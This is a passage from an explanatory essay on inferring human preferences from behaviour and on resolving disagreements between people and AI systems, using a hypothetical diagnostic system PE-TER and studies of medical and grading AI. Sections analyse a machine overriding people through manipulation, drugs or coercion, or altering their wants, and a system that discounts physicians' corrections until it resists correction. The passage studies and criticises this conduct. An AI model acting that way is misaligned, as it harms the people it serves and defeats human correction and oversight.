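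Economists have the same difficulty with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the product of a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future, and explains that choices alone don't determine all three. The patient's refusal looks the same whether he dreads bleeding more than death or overestimates how likely a bleed is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

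When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function, taken as a pair, by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of both. They find that choosing the simplest pairs by this measure leads to the wrong ones.

A program that contains a planner and a matching reward function can reproduce the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The three pairs above come close to this minimum, because each needs only the behaviour plus a brief instruction, such as "reward whatever he does". Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a brief instruction, so for any sensible account of a person there is another, about as simple, in which he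 wants the opposite.

A sensible account of the patient might be that he wants to live, fears a second bleed and gives too much weight to a vivid memory. It would have to specify how much excess weight he gives the memory, and describe his biases in every other decision just as precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like this make a sensible account long, so a search for the shortest program would not select it.

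They argue for this last step but don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest. The mirror-image problem is harder to avoid, since it arises in any language that can reverse a sign with little code.

People often agree when they judge each other's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, called normative assumptions, that they didn't learn from observation alone. These assumptions vary to some extent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So when a system labels someone irrational, the label depends on its designers' assumptions as well as on what the person did.

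### Why an imperfect planner invites an override

Suppose designers supply such an assumption, and the machine settles on one planner and one reward function. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider what it would do if it could replace the person's behaviour through manipulative advertising, drugs or coercion. Let V be the value of what she does unaided, measured by her own reward function, and V* the value of the best she could do. V equals V* if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise V is lower, and the machine gains V* − V by making her behave optimally. We should therefore expect a machine that maximises her reward to override her. They write that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

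In the off-switch game, the person's veto was valuable because she had information that the machine lacked. Here the machine treats her behaviour as fully explained, so it learns nothing from her veto. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the machine has the right reward function, that it can find the best behaviour and that intervening has no downside. If the machine has the exact opposite reward function instead, it will steer her towards what she least wants and count that as a gain.

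Even a rational person may not be safe from a machine that can change what she wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores 0.50 by her current wants, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The machine could change her so that she pursues something easy and scores 1 by her new wants but 0.49 by her old ones. If it assigns a 5% probability to the new wants counting as truly hers, the expected value of the change is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49, or about 0.52. That is higher than 0.50, so the machine makes the change.

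Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. The formalism also has no neutral starting point. They define an action as overriding someone's reward function when it leaves her doing badly by that function, so a machine that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. This definition covers much more than replacing her decision, and it leaves out the moral difference between forcing a drug on a patient and letting him make a mistake.

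### What 70 choices out of 100 reveal

The gain V* − V depends on the planner that the machine assumes. A small example shows by how much. Someone chooses between A and B a hundred times and picks A 70 times. Under noisy rationality,

P(A)/P(B) = exp(k × value difference)

where the value difference is the value of A minus the value of B, and k, the inverse of β in the off-switch game, measures how rational she is. The ratio here is 70/30, whose natural logarithm is 0.85, so the value difference is 0.85/k.

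The same data, in which she picks A 70% of the time, imply that A is worth 0.85 more than B if k = 1 and 8.5 more if k = 0.1. The difference is larger with the lower k because a person who chooses that carelessly would pick A 70% of the time only if it were far better. A machine that switches all her B choices to A changes 30% of her choices, so it would calculate an average gain of 0.25 per choice with k = 1 and 2.5 with k = 0.1.

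| Assumption about her | Inferred value of A minus B | Apparent effect of an override, per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, k = 1 | 0.85 | Always A: gains 0.25 |
| Noisily rational, k = 0.1 | 8.5 | Always A: gains 2.5 |
| Anti-rational, k = −1 | −0.85 | Always B: gains 0.59 |
| Never errs, with reasons that vary unseen | 0.85 on average | Always A: loses 0.36 |

The last row uses an older interpretation of the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces today's methods to the logit model of the economist Daniel McFadden. In that model, a person can always pick what is best for her at the time, while her reasons vary in ways the observer can't see. She might choose B on days when her stomach hurts. Her B choices are then correct, and switching them to A loses the benefit of her knowing how she feels. So the same 100 choices can make an override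 look very valuable, slightly valuable or harmful.

Some of these differences matter only for certain purposes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a machine using the noisy-rationality model still ranks all courses of action correctly even if its positive value of k is wrong, so it would correctly infer that she prefers A. But deciding whether to override her also requires weighing her gain against the harm of overriding. If each override does 1 unit of harm through annoyance and lost trust, the 30 overrides in 100 choices do an average of 0.3 units of harm per choice. A machine that assumes k = 1 calculates a gain of only 0.25 per choice and doesn't override her, while one that assumes k = 0.1 calculates a gain of 2.5 and does.

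The same thing can happen between patients. Suppose two of them have identical records except for a note in one file, which leads the system to assume a lower k for that patient. He will appear to have ten times as much at stake and will get more interventions. His later choices can't correct the assumption, since both values of k fit them equally well.

### Evidence beyond the choices

It is still possible to learn what someone wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* stresses that reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified limits on what people might want can distinguish cases that a passive record of behaviour can't. Each of these adds its own assumption.

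Stated regret is the most familiar evidence. If the smoker says he wishes he had quit, that counts against the theory that he smokes because he likes it on balance. This assumes that he is sincere, that his regret should count for more than his desire to smoke when he lights the cigarette, and that he regrets the decision and not just its outcome. The patient with the clot might regret his refusal if the clot grew, even if refusing had been reasonable given what he knew.

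A decision may also change after reflection. If the patient refuses, hears the mortality figures again, thinks overnight and accepts, his first answer may have been a mistake. That conclusion assumes that the second answer came from better thinking, rather than tiredness or pressure from the system to change his mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This shows that the argument persuaded them, but someone still has to judge whether it was a good one.

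Psychologists have also documented biases that most people share. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, explains this well. A machine that wrongly attributes her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again. Explaining a decision by a known bias requires assuming that it is the right bias and that it affected this person in this decision.

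Sometimes a person's goal is known independently of their behaviour. In tennis, the rules define winning, so economists can treat the server's reward as given and infer her beliefs from how she serves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this also requires reasonable restrictions on what those beliefs could be. Medicine has few cases like this. Survival resembles a score, but the dispute is usually about whether the patient values it above everything else.

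It may also help to look at how a person decides. In the poker example, Alice's reasoning would reveal her goal by showing whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the observer interprets the steps of her reasoning correctly. Clinicians use similar evidence when they ask a patient to explain a refusal.

Choices reveal more about preferences in some settings than in others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make repeated yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and whose preferences consist of a trade-off between two types of mistake. Under stated conditions, an observer can identify the trade-off exactly without assuming that the person decides optimally, and greater uncertainty makes this easier. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem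 because the study restricts the task and the form of the preferences, while the theorem does not. A single refusal in an emergency department does not provide the series of decisions that this method requires.

### Attempts to learn people's biases

Evans and colleagues built a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. Hyperbolic discounting is a bias in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. For example, if a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + d, then $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.4 against 3.2). People with this bias make plans and then abandon them.

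The program analysed the movements of simulated people around a small grid of restaurants. In one example, a person went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The program, which allowed for temptation along the way, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. That would be a weak basis for an override, since it leaves a 41% probability that the person did not.

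Evans and colleagues also asked volunteers to explain similar walks, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are right, because both might rest on the same normative assumptions. The program's explanations were also limited to the types of deviation that its designers had included.

Shah and colleagues tried to drop that restriction by training a neural network to imitate a person's planner, whatever its biases. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but the network could still conclude that someone pursuing a reward was trying to minimise its opposite. They therefore also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the researchers already know what people want in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the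 wrong bias, but the neural network's inaccuracy as a planner outweighed that benefit.

More recent work still relies on assumptions of this kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that any method based on behaviour alone needs strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who chooses badly at first and improves with experience. Under particular assumptions about how the person improves, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what the person wants. They also show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This matters for a patient who is new to an illness, because his early choices may be poor evidence of what he will want once he understands it.

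### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

If every model of human behaviour is wrong, it matters how much damage a small mistake does. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming noisy rationality made inference much worse, including in a driving task with a short-sighted driver. In many cases, however, assuming the right type of bias gave much better results, even when its assumed strength was wrong.

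Theorists disagree about how far to trust rewards inferred from behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny departure from the assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is adversarial, since it alters the person's behaviour at the points the machine observes. They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the human model, so a more accurate model lowers the upper bound on the reward error.

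Roughly, the condition requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their experiments, which used simulated biases and human players of a computer game, they found no large errors from small mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function best fits the data, which is false in most real cases, and measure the distance between reward functions in a way that reveals little about whether they lead to similar actions. Using a distance based on how reward functions rank courses of action, Skalse and Abate find that even an arbitrarily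 small mistake about how much someone discounts the future removes any guarantee of a good inference.

Some rewards and penalties cancel out at only one discount rate. A penalty of 900 today and a reward of 1,000 next year cancel out for someone who values next year's rewards at 90% of today's. For someone who values them at 91%, the pair is worth 10. An observer can add any number of such pairs to a person's reward function without changing her predicted behaviour at 90%, but at 91%, enough of them would outweigh everything she cares about.

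These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of them. Experiments suggest that ordinary mistakes often do moderate damage. The worst case still matters for an override, because the person may have no chance to correct the machine afterwards. The reassuring theorem also requires the real person's behaviour to be log-concave. Designers can check this for their model, but to check it for a patient they would need to know how he would behave if he wanted different things.

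### Whether there is a rational agent inside

All of these methods assume that a person has a definite reward function and that biases hide it. Behavioural economists have argued about a similar assumption, because they want to measure people's welfare from choices that are often inconsistent.

Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), propose a criterion that avoids guessing at hidden preferences. Option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when both are available, whatever the circumstances. If her choice changes with the order of presentation or the time of day, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. If she picks A 70 times out of 100 and B the other 30, the criterion doesn't rank A above B for her, so it gives no reason to override her choices of B.

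The criterion often gives a planner no answer, for example about a smoker who buys cigarettes on some days and refuses them on others. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Her stepping out does not show that she wanted to be hit. Analysts must then decide again which choices are mistakes, but they need evidence of a specific misunderstanding.

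Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the broader practice of removing errors from choices to find someone's true preferences. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, without evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control wouldn't necessarily settle which he prefers. Correct reasoning doesn't determine how much someone should want cake, so there may be no hidden preference for an observer to recover.

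If they are right, more data alone would not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the more limited point that, in AI systems trained on human preferences, a learned reward can produce useful behaviour without measuring anyone's welfare. A system that overrides the diner to satisfy his "true" preference may be imposing a preference that its designers made up.

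The objection is weaker when a person has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. The confused woman with gangrenous feet plans what she will do once they have healed. Nobody needs to find a rational agent inside her to see that refusing surgery won't help her carry out those plans. Her doctors do need to know that her feet won't heal, however, and they can't learn that from her refusal.

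## What a disagreement reveals about who is mistaken

A person's refusal to accept an AI's answer can't alone show that the person is irrational, but on a question of fact, someone can often check afterwards who was right. Over many questions, the person and the AI each build up a track record, and the two records together give the odds on who is wrong the next time they disagree.

Suppose that PE-TER and a physician look at the same scans and answer yes or no to whether there is a clot. PE-TER is right at a rate s and the physician at a rate r. Their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so the proportion of disagreements in which PE-TER is right is

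s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)]

If PE-TER is 90% accurate (s = 0.9) and the physician is 80% accurate (r = 0.8), they disagree on 26 scans in every 100. PE-TER is right on 18 of these (69%) and the physician on 8 (31%). The physician's share is about three times the 10% that a hospital might expect if it knew only PE-TER's accuracy. If PE-TER's accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in 96% of disagreements.

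The table gives the result for these and some other invented cases.

| Situation | System's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | Disagreements in which the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 80% | 26 | 69% |
| More accurate system | 99% | 80% | 21 | 96% |
| Shared errors (both wrong on 8 questions in 100) | 90% | 80% | 14 | 86% |
| Person has private information | 70% | 95% | 32 | 11% |
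| System outside its training conditions | 60% | 80% | 44 | 27% |

A system that learns from physicians' diagnoses may repeat the physicians' mistakes. When the system and a physician share errors, the more accurate one is more likely to be right when they disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors are independent, PE-TER and the physician are both wrong in under 3% of the cases on which they agree, compared with 9% in the table's example of shared errors. Pozzi and colleagues call this problem "false confirmation", in which a physician becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis because the system has made the same one.

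A system that is right in most disagreements can still be wrong in most of those where the person has information it lacks. For example, people who remember how a drug affected them may be right 95% of the time about whether they will tolerate it, while a system without that history is right 70% of the time. If such cases make up a tenth of the total, the system can still be right 90% of the time overall, compared with 80% for people, and right in about 69% of all disagreements. But when it disagrees with people who remember the drug's effects, it is right only 11% of the time.

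A system's accuracy can also drop when patients or equipment differ from those in its training data. Disagreements then become more frequent, so a sudden rise in them is a reason to check the system.

When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides of a disagreement can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students who often get different answers to their maths homework. When their answers differ, each student is right 40% of the time and both are wrong 20% of the time. If PE-TER and the physician were choosing among several diagnoses and never made the same mistake, PE-TER would be right in 64% of their disagreements, the physician in 29% and neither in 7%.

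### Why high odds of error do not show irrationality

Even the 96% figure concerns only who is wrong, not why. Someone who reasons perfectly from evidence that is misleading one time in five will be right 80% of the time, the same rate as the physician in the example.

Disagreement can be weak evidence of impairment. Suppose 2% of patients are impaired and answer at random, while the rest are right 80% of the time. When a patient disagrees with a system that is 99% accurate, the probability that he is impaired rises from 2% to just under 5%. That may be a reason to talk to him. But if the system labelled everyone who disagreed with it as impaired, about 95% of the labels would be wrong.

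The formula also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether there is a clot is such a question, but whether to risk another bleed also depends on the patient's values, which a record of accurate scan readings doesn't measure.

### Giving way to an equal or standing firm

When both sides have equal track records, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being right. Philosophers call two people who are equally well placed to answer a question "epistemic peers", and are divided over how peers should respond when they disagree.

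In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), the philosopher David Christensen defends the conciliatory view, on which a person should often become much less confident after learning that a peer disagrees. In his main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Each should now consider the two answers about equally likely, and many opponents of the conciliatory view accept this.

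Philosophers who hold the steadfast view think it can be reasonable to keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that a person may have insights or evidence that he can't fully communicate to his peer. The usual reply is that the peer may have such insights or evidence too. In an example by Richard Feldman, two people with equally good eyesight look out at the same lawn, and one sees the dean while the other sees nobody. Each has a private experience that the other can't share, and Feldman thinks both should lose confidence. PE-TER and the patient are in a similar position, since it has data he has never seen and he has memories it can't process. Anyone who favours one of them needs a reason to think that one's private evidence is better for this question.

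Thomas Kelly defends standing firm in a different way. Suppose the evidence supports giving a claim a probability of 0.2. One peer correctly arrives at 0.2, while the other misjudges the same evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they meet in the middle at 0.5, the peer who reasoned well seems to give up a correct answer because of the other's mistake. Christensen answers that conciliation is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees. It doesn't make the second peer's final opinion reasonable, because he should also have assessed the original evidence properly. Kelly is right that one peer reasoned better than the other, but it is hard to turn that difference into a rule for a machine. A system that has misjudged the evidence will also calculate that it has judged it well, so it would stand firm when it shouldn't.

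A person can also consider someone a peer in general and still expect to be right if they disagree on a particular question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man is very confident that global warming is happening and believes that Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. If Taylor turned out to deny it, he would think it over 95% likely that he was right and she was wrong. A system could reason the same way on the questions where it is most confident. Whether it should depends on how often its most confident answers have been right, which someone can measure before any dispute arises.

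### The independence principle

Christensen traces the dispute between the two camps to a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, a person deciding how much weight to give someone else's opinion on a question should not rely on the reasoning behind their own. This rules out arguing that the drug is clearly right for the patient, so he is wrong to refuse it and his refusal can be ignored. Anyone could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts who disagreed with them.

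Disagreement alone doesn't show who is mistaken. Suppose two equally reliable thermometers in the same room read 72 and 75. The person holding the first couldn't reasonably conclude that the second was broken just because it didn't read 72. He would need other evidence, such as a crack in the glass.

Independence allows people to consider track records, whether anyone is tired, drunk or biased, and how carefully each side checked, so it doesn't require treating everyone as an equal. The formula at the start of this section satisfies independence because anyone could calculate the odds before either side had seen the scan. PE-TER breaks the principle if it lowers its estimate of the patient's judgement because he refused a drug it had recommended. Its only evidence against him would then be its own conclusion about the drug, which is what they disagree about.

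A system that does this repeatedly can become immune to correction. Suppose that PE-TER scored 90% in validation tests but is right only 60% of the time at a new hospital, where the physicians are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, PE-TER and the physicians agree on 56% of the scans. PE-TER still assumes that it is 90% accurate, so it infers from this rate of agreement that the physicians are only 57.5% accurate. It calculates that it is right in 87% of the disagreements, when it is actually right in 27%. If its performance gets worse, its rating of the physicians falls further, and it gives their corrections less weight when the hospital most needs them.

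More disagreements would not help PE-TER discover the problem. A good system with poor physicians can produce the same rate of agreement as a poor system with good physicians, and only checks against the true answers can distinguish the two. Christensen describes a similar situation among people. A graduate student in meteorology finds that a stranger in the seminar, who seemed sensible at first, disagrees with him about many largely unrelated claims. The disagreements are good evidence that at least one of them is unreliable, but they don't show which one, though the student may be tempted to write the stranger off.

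*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's wording of Independence and proposes a version that avoids them. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen concedes that existing versions tend to be vague or ambiguous and that a precise one is hard to write. One difficulty is deciding which reasoning counts as disputed. PE-TER's inference from the refusal is a clear case, however, because PE-TER has no evidence against the patient apart from its own recommendation.

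### When an implausible claim is evidence of a malfunction

Critics of Independence reply that some claims are so implausible that making them is itself a sign that something is wrong. If a friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5, it seems absurd to keep treating her as a peer until there is independent evidence that she is mistaken.

Christensen agrees about the friend but thinks that Independence can explain why. In his version, one diner works out the bill on paper, checks it, repeats it on a reliable calculator and gets $43 every time. The friend appears to have been just as careful but announces $45. Two people this careful will almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or only going through the motions. The diner can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for his friend, so he can reasonably keep his answer.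 His argument doesn't rely on the figure of $43, and he could have made it before the bill arrived.

The same argument fails with mental arithmetic. People often make mistakes in their heads without noticing, so an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation, and the diner can't rule out that he made it. The argument therefore works only if the method is so reliable that ordinary error is practically impossible, and if one side can rule out a malfunction in itself better than in the other. Christensen notes that people almost never disagree about questions that meet this standard, so the argument offers little help with controversial ones. The treatment of very small lung clots is controversial. Pozzi and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and say that the guidelines leave room for discretion, so a patient who declines the drug has not said anything bizarre.

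A machine may also be bad at detecting its own malfunctions. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra but leaves them feeling clear-headed. After swallowing a pill that might be the drug or a placebo, he should be much less confident in his algebra, however obvious his answers seem. A system working outside its training conditions is in a similar position, because its outputs may look the same as usual.

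Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that something unusual has happened. A user who tells a chatbot that London is not the capital of the UK may be testing it. The case of the woman who expects her gangrenous feet to heal is closer to a real malfunction, since any surgeon who examined her feet would disagree with her. But surgeons would find the Christian Scientist's trust in prayer just as implausible. An implausible claim can justify finding out how the person reached it, and doing so is how we can tell these two patients apart.

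### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Many systems are more accurate than the people who consult them, which raises the question of how far those people should defer. One answer is preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The main argument for it is based on track records. Consider a system that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person who answers 80% correctly. She will be right 90% of the time if she always adopts the system's answer, but only 85% of the time if she keeps her own in a random half of their disagreements.

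Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), argues that the familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Such a system can fail without the hesitation or self-contradiction that may show when a human expert is beyond her competence. If the system also selects what its users see, it can make its errors harder for them to find. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output has no reasons left, so she can't explain the decision or notice when it stops making sense.

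Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is one strong reason among others. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
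- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is the reply to the track-record argument. In the earlier example, the person had private information in a tenth of cases. If she kept her own answer in those cases and adopted the system's in the rest, she would be right 92.5% of the time, which is better than always deferring. The gain depends on her recognising those cases. Someone who wrongly believes she usually has private information will do worse than someone who always defers.

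Lange's default is still close to preemption. Where none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, even if her own reasoning points firmly the other way. But he thinks few current systems will easily qualify for such deference, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and ways for users to detect their failures. He considers it reasonable to distrust a system that lacks these. A patient who says that the system doesn't know how the drug affected him last time is giving a recognised reason for not deferring.

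### Overlooking a fact and interpreting it differently

Two sides can disagree because one of them missed something or because they interpreted the same information differently. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, call the first an attention difference and the second a comprehension difference. If a system points out an abnormality on an X-ray that the radiologist overlooked, they have an attention difference. If a manager and a system both notice a gap in an applicant's employment, but the manager treats it as a warning and the system treats it as irrelevant, they have a comprehension difference.

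In the paper's mathematical model, when a disagreement comes from an attention difference, the system can always persuade a rational person by showing her what she missed. When it comes from a comprehension difference, meaning that they interpret the same features differently, the system can persuade her only if she is sufficiently worse at interpreting them than it is. Irrationality is therefore rarely needed to explain an attention difference. The system can also be the one that missed a fact, as PE-TER did with the last bleed that the patient remembered.

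Their main result is that a system can be more persuasive when it hides its reasons. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of cancer at 90% if she knew she had overlooked something, and at 40% if she knew that she and the system had only interpreted the same features differently. She changes her diagnosis if her estimate is at least 50%. If the system gives only its recommendation and she thinks both explanations are equally likely, she estimates 65% and follows the recommendation, even when the real cause is a difference in interpretation. A radiologist who rarely misses anything might put the chance of an oversight at 10%, so she would estimate the chance of cancer at 45% and keep her own diagnosis.

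Li and colleagues show that hiding an AI system's reasons can improve decisions, because some experts reject good advice to protect their reputations. Following the system on a matter of interpretation suggests that its judgement is better than the expert's, so a less skilled expert may ignore correct advice to look more skilled. This dissent is a rational response to how employers judge people, though an observer might mistake it for bias. But hiding the reasons could also lead a physician to abandon a sound interpretation because she assumes she missed something. These results come from a theoretical model that assumes everyone updates their beliefs correctly, so they don't establish how often either outcome occurs in hospitals.

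### The debate over physicians and medical AI

Writers on medical ethics have turned these general positions into advice for physicians like Dr. Parker. Pozzi and colleagues review three proposals: that she should defer to the system, that she should be able to overrule it, and that she should consult another physician.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They think it is reasonable for the dermatologist to defer to the algorithm, since it has probably learned from several experts' opinions. But they acknowledge that the dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the result without knowing how the algorithm reached it. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch go further, arguing that a practitioner has an epistemic obligation to follow a superior system, though they worry that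 doing so would violate patient-centred medicine. Pozzi and colleagues object that published claims about medical AI often exaggerate its accuracy, and that diagnostic accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment.

Many guidelines require that a human be able to overrule an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these guidelines don't explain when the human should do so. Overruling a system can be disastrous. At the Alton Towers theme park in 2015, staff overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured.

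Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the system's must get a second opinion from another physician. They argue that two physicians can explain their thinking to each other and share responsibility, which neither can do with a machine. The rule can also improve accuracy if the second physician's errors are independent. Suppose she is also right 80% of the time and her answer settles each dispute about the scans. The final answer is then right in 80% of disagreements, compared with 69% if the hospital always sided with PE-TER. But if she makes exactly the same mistakes as her colleague, she will always side with him, and the final answer will be right in only 31% of disagreements.

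The rule also does nothing when the physician and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues add that lung clots need prompt treatment, so waiting for another opinion could harm the patient, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment.

In their later work with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel ask what a physician should do when she and a diagnostic system disagree and neither is obviously mistaken. They call a disagreement meaningful only if the physician can understand how the system might have reached its diagnosis. Otherwise, disagreeing with the system is like disagreeing with a parrot, which repeats sentences without representing what they mean. When the system's diagnosis is reasonable, the physician should give reasons for rejecting it, as she would with a colleague's opinion. She still makes the final decision and has what they call a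 "prerogative to be wrong", because only she can take responsibility.

This duty comes from her responsibility to the patient and does not imply that the system knows better. Kempt and colleagues worry about hospitals ignoring this difference. Some researchers have proposed that a system should offer a diagnosis only when its confidence is well above the individual physician's success rate. Kempt and colleagues expect that scoring physicians this way would discourage them from suggesting rare diseases. Physicians might also avoid conflict by letting the system diagnose first and then agreeing with it, which would remove the independent judgement that made disagreement informative.

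Some philosophers deny that medical AI is an epistemic authority. They argue that medicine rests on a scientific method that looks for causes, while these systems find statistical correlations, so physicians should treat them as useful tools. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the opposing view that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust without being an expert. They also think something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Whether AI is an authority matters for preemption, since only an authority could give a physician grounds to set her own reasons aside. It matters less for estimating who is right, because a track record helps with that even when it belongs to a simple instrument such as a thermometer.

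Pozzi and colleagues want to identify what the disagreement is about instead of asking who has authority. PE-TER and Dr. Parker may be using different evidence, in which case they can pool it, repeat a test or wait for more information. They may agree on the evidence but weigh it differently, for instance if PE-TER gives the patient's earlier bleeding less importance than she does. Or they may be protecting the patient from different harms, since the cautious choice is a full dose of blood thinner if the main worry is another clot, but close monitoring if it is a bleed.

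In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma conclude that no standard protocol could handle all of these disagreements. Their position is open to the objection they raise against the guidelines on overruling, since a physician in an emergency department still needs to know what to do. If she can identify the type of disagreement, she at least knows whom to ask. Another physician can help with a doubtful scan, but only the patient can say which harm he most wants to avoid. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether physicians should tell patients that the system disagreed, but a patient can't settle a dispute over which harm matters more if he never hears about it.

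## Experiments on people and AI systems that disagree

Dr. Parker can learn from track records how often PE-TER is likely to be right when she disagrees with it, but not in which cases. To study how well people tell good advice from bad, researchers give them questions with known answers and pair some of the questions with wrong advice. People often accept the wrong advice, and they also reject good advice, sometimes in the same study. In fewer experiments, researchers contradict an AI model and record how it responds.

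### Teachers who review a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review the grade on one piece of student work. The work had five parts, and teachers saw a checklist marking each part as correct or incorrect, along with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

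In the harsh version, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points under the colleague label and 1.58 under the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which gives the paper's headline figure of 22%. A teacher who kept the proposed grade of 5 would have missed by 3 points. So teachers removed about half of the error even under the AI label, and most of the remaining error would have occurred even if a colleague had proposed the grade.

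In the lenient version, the average miss was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, but its confidence interval is wide, from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so an effect as large as the one in the harsh version is still possible. However, Goulas and colleagues report that when they analysed both versions together, the AI label made significantly more difference after a harsh grade.

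The checklist contained everything a teacher needed, so it should have made no difference who proposed the 5. The experiment is good evidence that the AI label drew some teachers away from the fair grade. It can't show which teachers, because each saw only one label. Real grading also rarely comes with a checklist. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that when work is ambiguous, teachers might rely more on an AI grader or trust their own judgement more.

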